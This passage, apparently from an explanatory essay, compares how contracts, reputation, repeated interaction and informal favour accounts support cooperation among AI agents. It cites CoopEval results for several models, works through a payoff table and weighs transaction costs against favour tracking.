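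A model can score above 1 with contracts because other agents pay it. Without any mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o almost never cooperated.

Contracts did best at first, but repeated interaction did almost as well once the less successful models had become rare. Capable agents that keep meeting can therefore do nearly as well by returning favours as by signing contracts, and returning favours doesn't require anyone to enforce an agreement.

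Reputation did worst of the four mechanisms, although Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four can support full cooperation. Agents cooperated less when they had the longer chain, even though it includes the kind of information that standing rules need to recognise a justified refusal. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which neither image scoring nor standing recommends. Cooperation rose when future rounds became less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts.

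In the reputation games, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about what others intended or would do. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the agents struggled partly because they had no way to agree on how to interpret a history. Reputations worked much better in ALIGN, where recipients wrote messages of praise or criticism and all the agents in a group were copies of one model. Tewolde also warns that the ranking in CoopEval could change with different versions of the mechanisms it compares.

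The models were good at writing contracts for some games. In the Public Goods Game, 94% of their proposals made cooperation at least as good as refusal whatever the other players did, and 81% did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Contracts for the Trust Game were harder to write. Claude's succeeded 83% of the time, while the other models' success rates were between 50% and 67%.

### What do contracts require that favours do not?

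A contract can make helping worthwhile even if two agents will never meet again. Suppose A and B each have a slot that the other needs, and they agree that an agent that refuses while the other helps must pay it 1.5. The payoffs to A become:

| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 2 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| A refuses | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 0 |

A now does better by helping, whatever B does. Any payment above 1, the amount A loses by giving up a slot, has this effect. Neither agent has to remember the other or weigh future payoffs.

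A contract to pay for help works only if the agents can define what counts as help, check whether it was given and collect the payment. They also need something of value to pay with and permission from their principals to commit it. In CoopEval, the program applied every contract automatically and at no cost. A favour account needs much less, because A can keep its own notes and stop helping B, but A may lose a slot before it learns that B won't return the favour.

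Very small favours may not be worth a contract. If a slot is worth 1 cent to A and 3 cents to B, the exchange creates a gain of 2 cents, but a payment through AgentValve costs at least 4 cents to process. Even the average blockchain fee that Ramji and colleagues used, 1.7 cents, would take most of the gain. A and B could instead keep a favour account and settle the difference with one payment after a hundred favours.

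Favours also suit help that is hard to describe in advance. A might want B to give way if an urgent job comes up, or to mention any problems it notices in A's code. To put this in a contract, A and B would have to define what counts as urgent and which problems matter. With a favour account, A can decide afterwards how useful B has been and respond accordingly.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* considers an extreme case in which agents can hardly tell whether anyone has done them a favour. It describes a protocol that lets honest agents deal with each other reliably and limits the damage each malicious agent can do. An honest agent's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of its interactions and doesn't depend on how many agents there are.

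A contract or an immediate payment is better than favour tracking for a large favour to a stranger, or to an agent that is about to leave. If B will be gone tomorrow and nobody else will learn of the favour, A should ask for payment before it gives up the slot.
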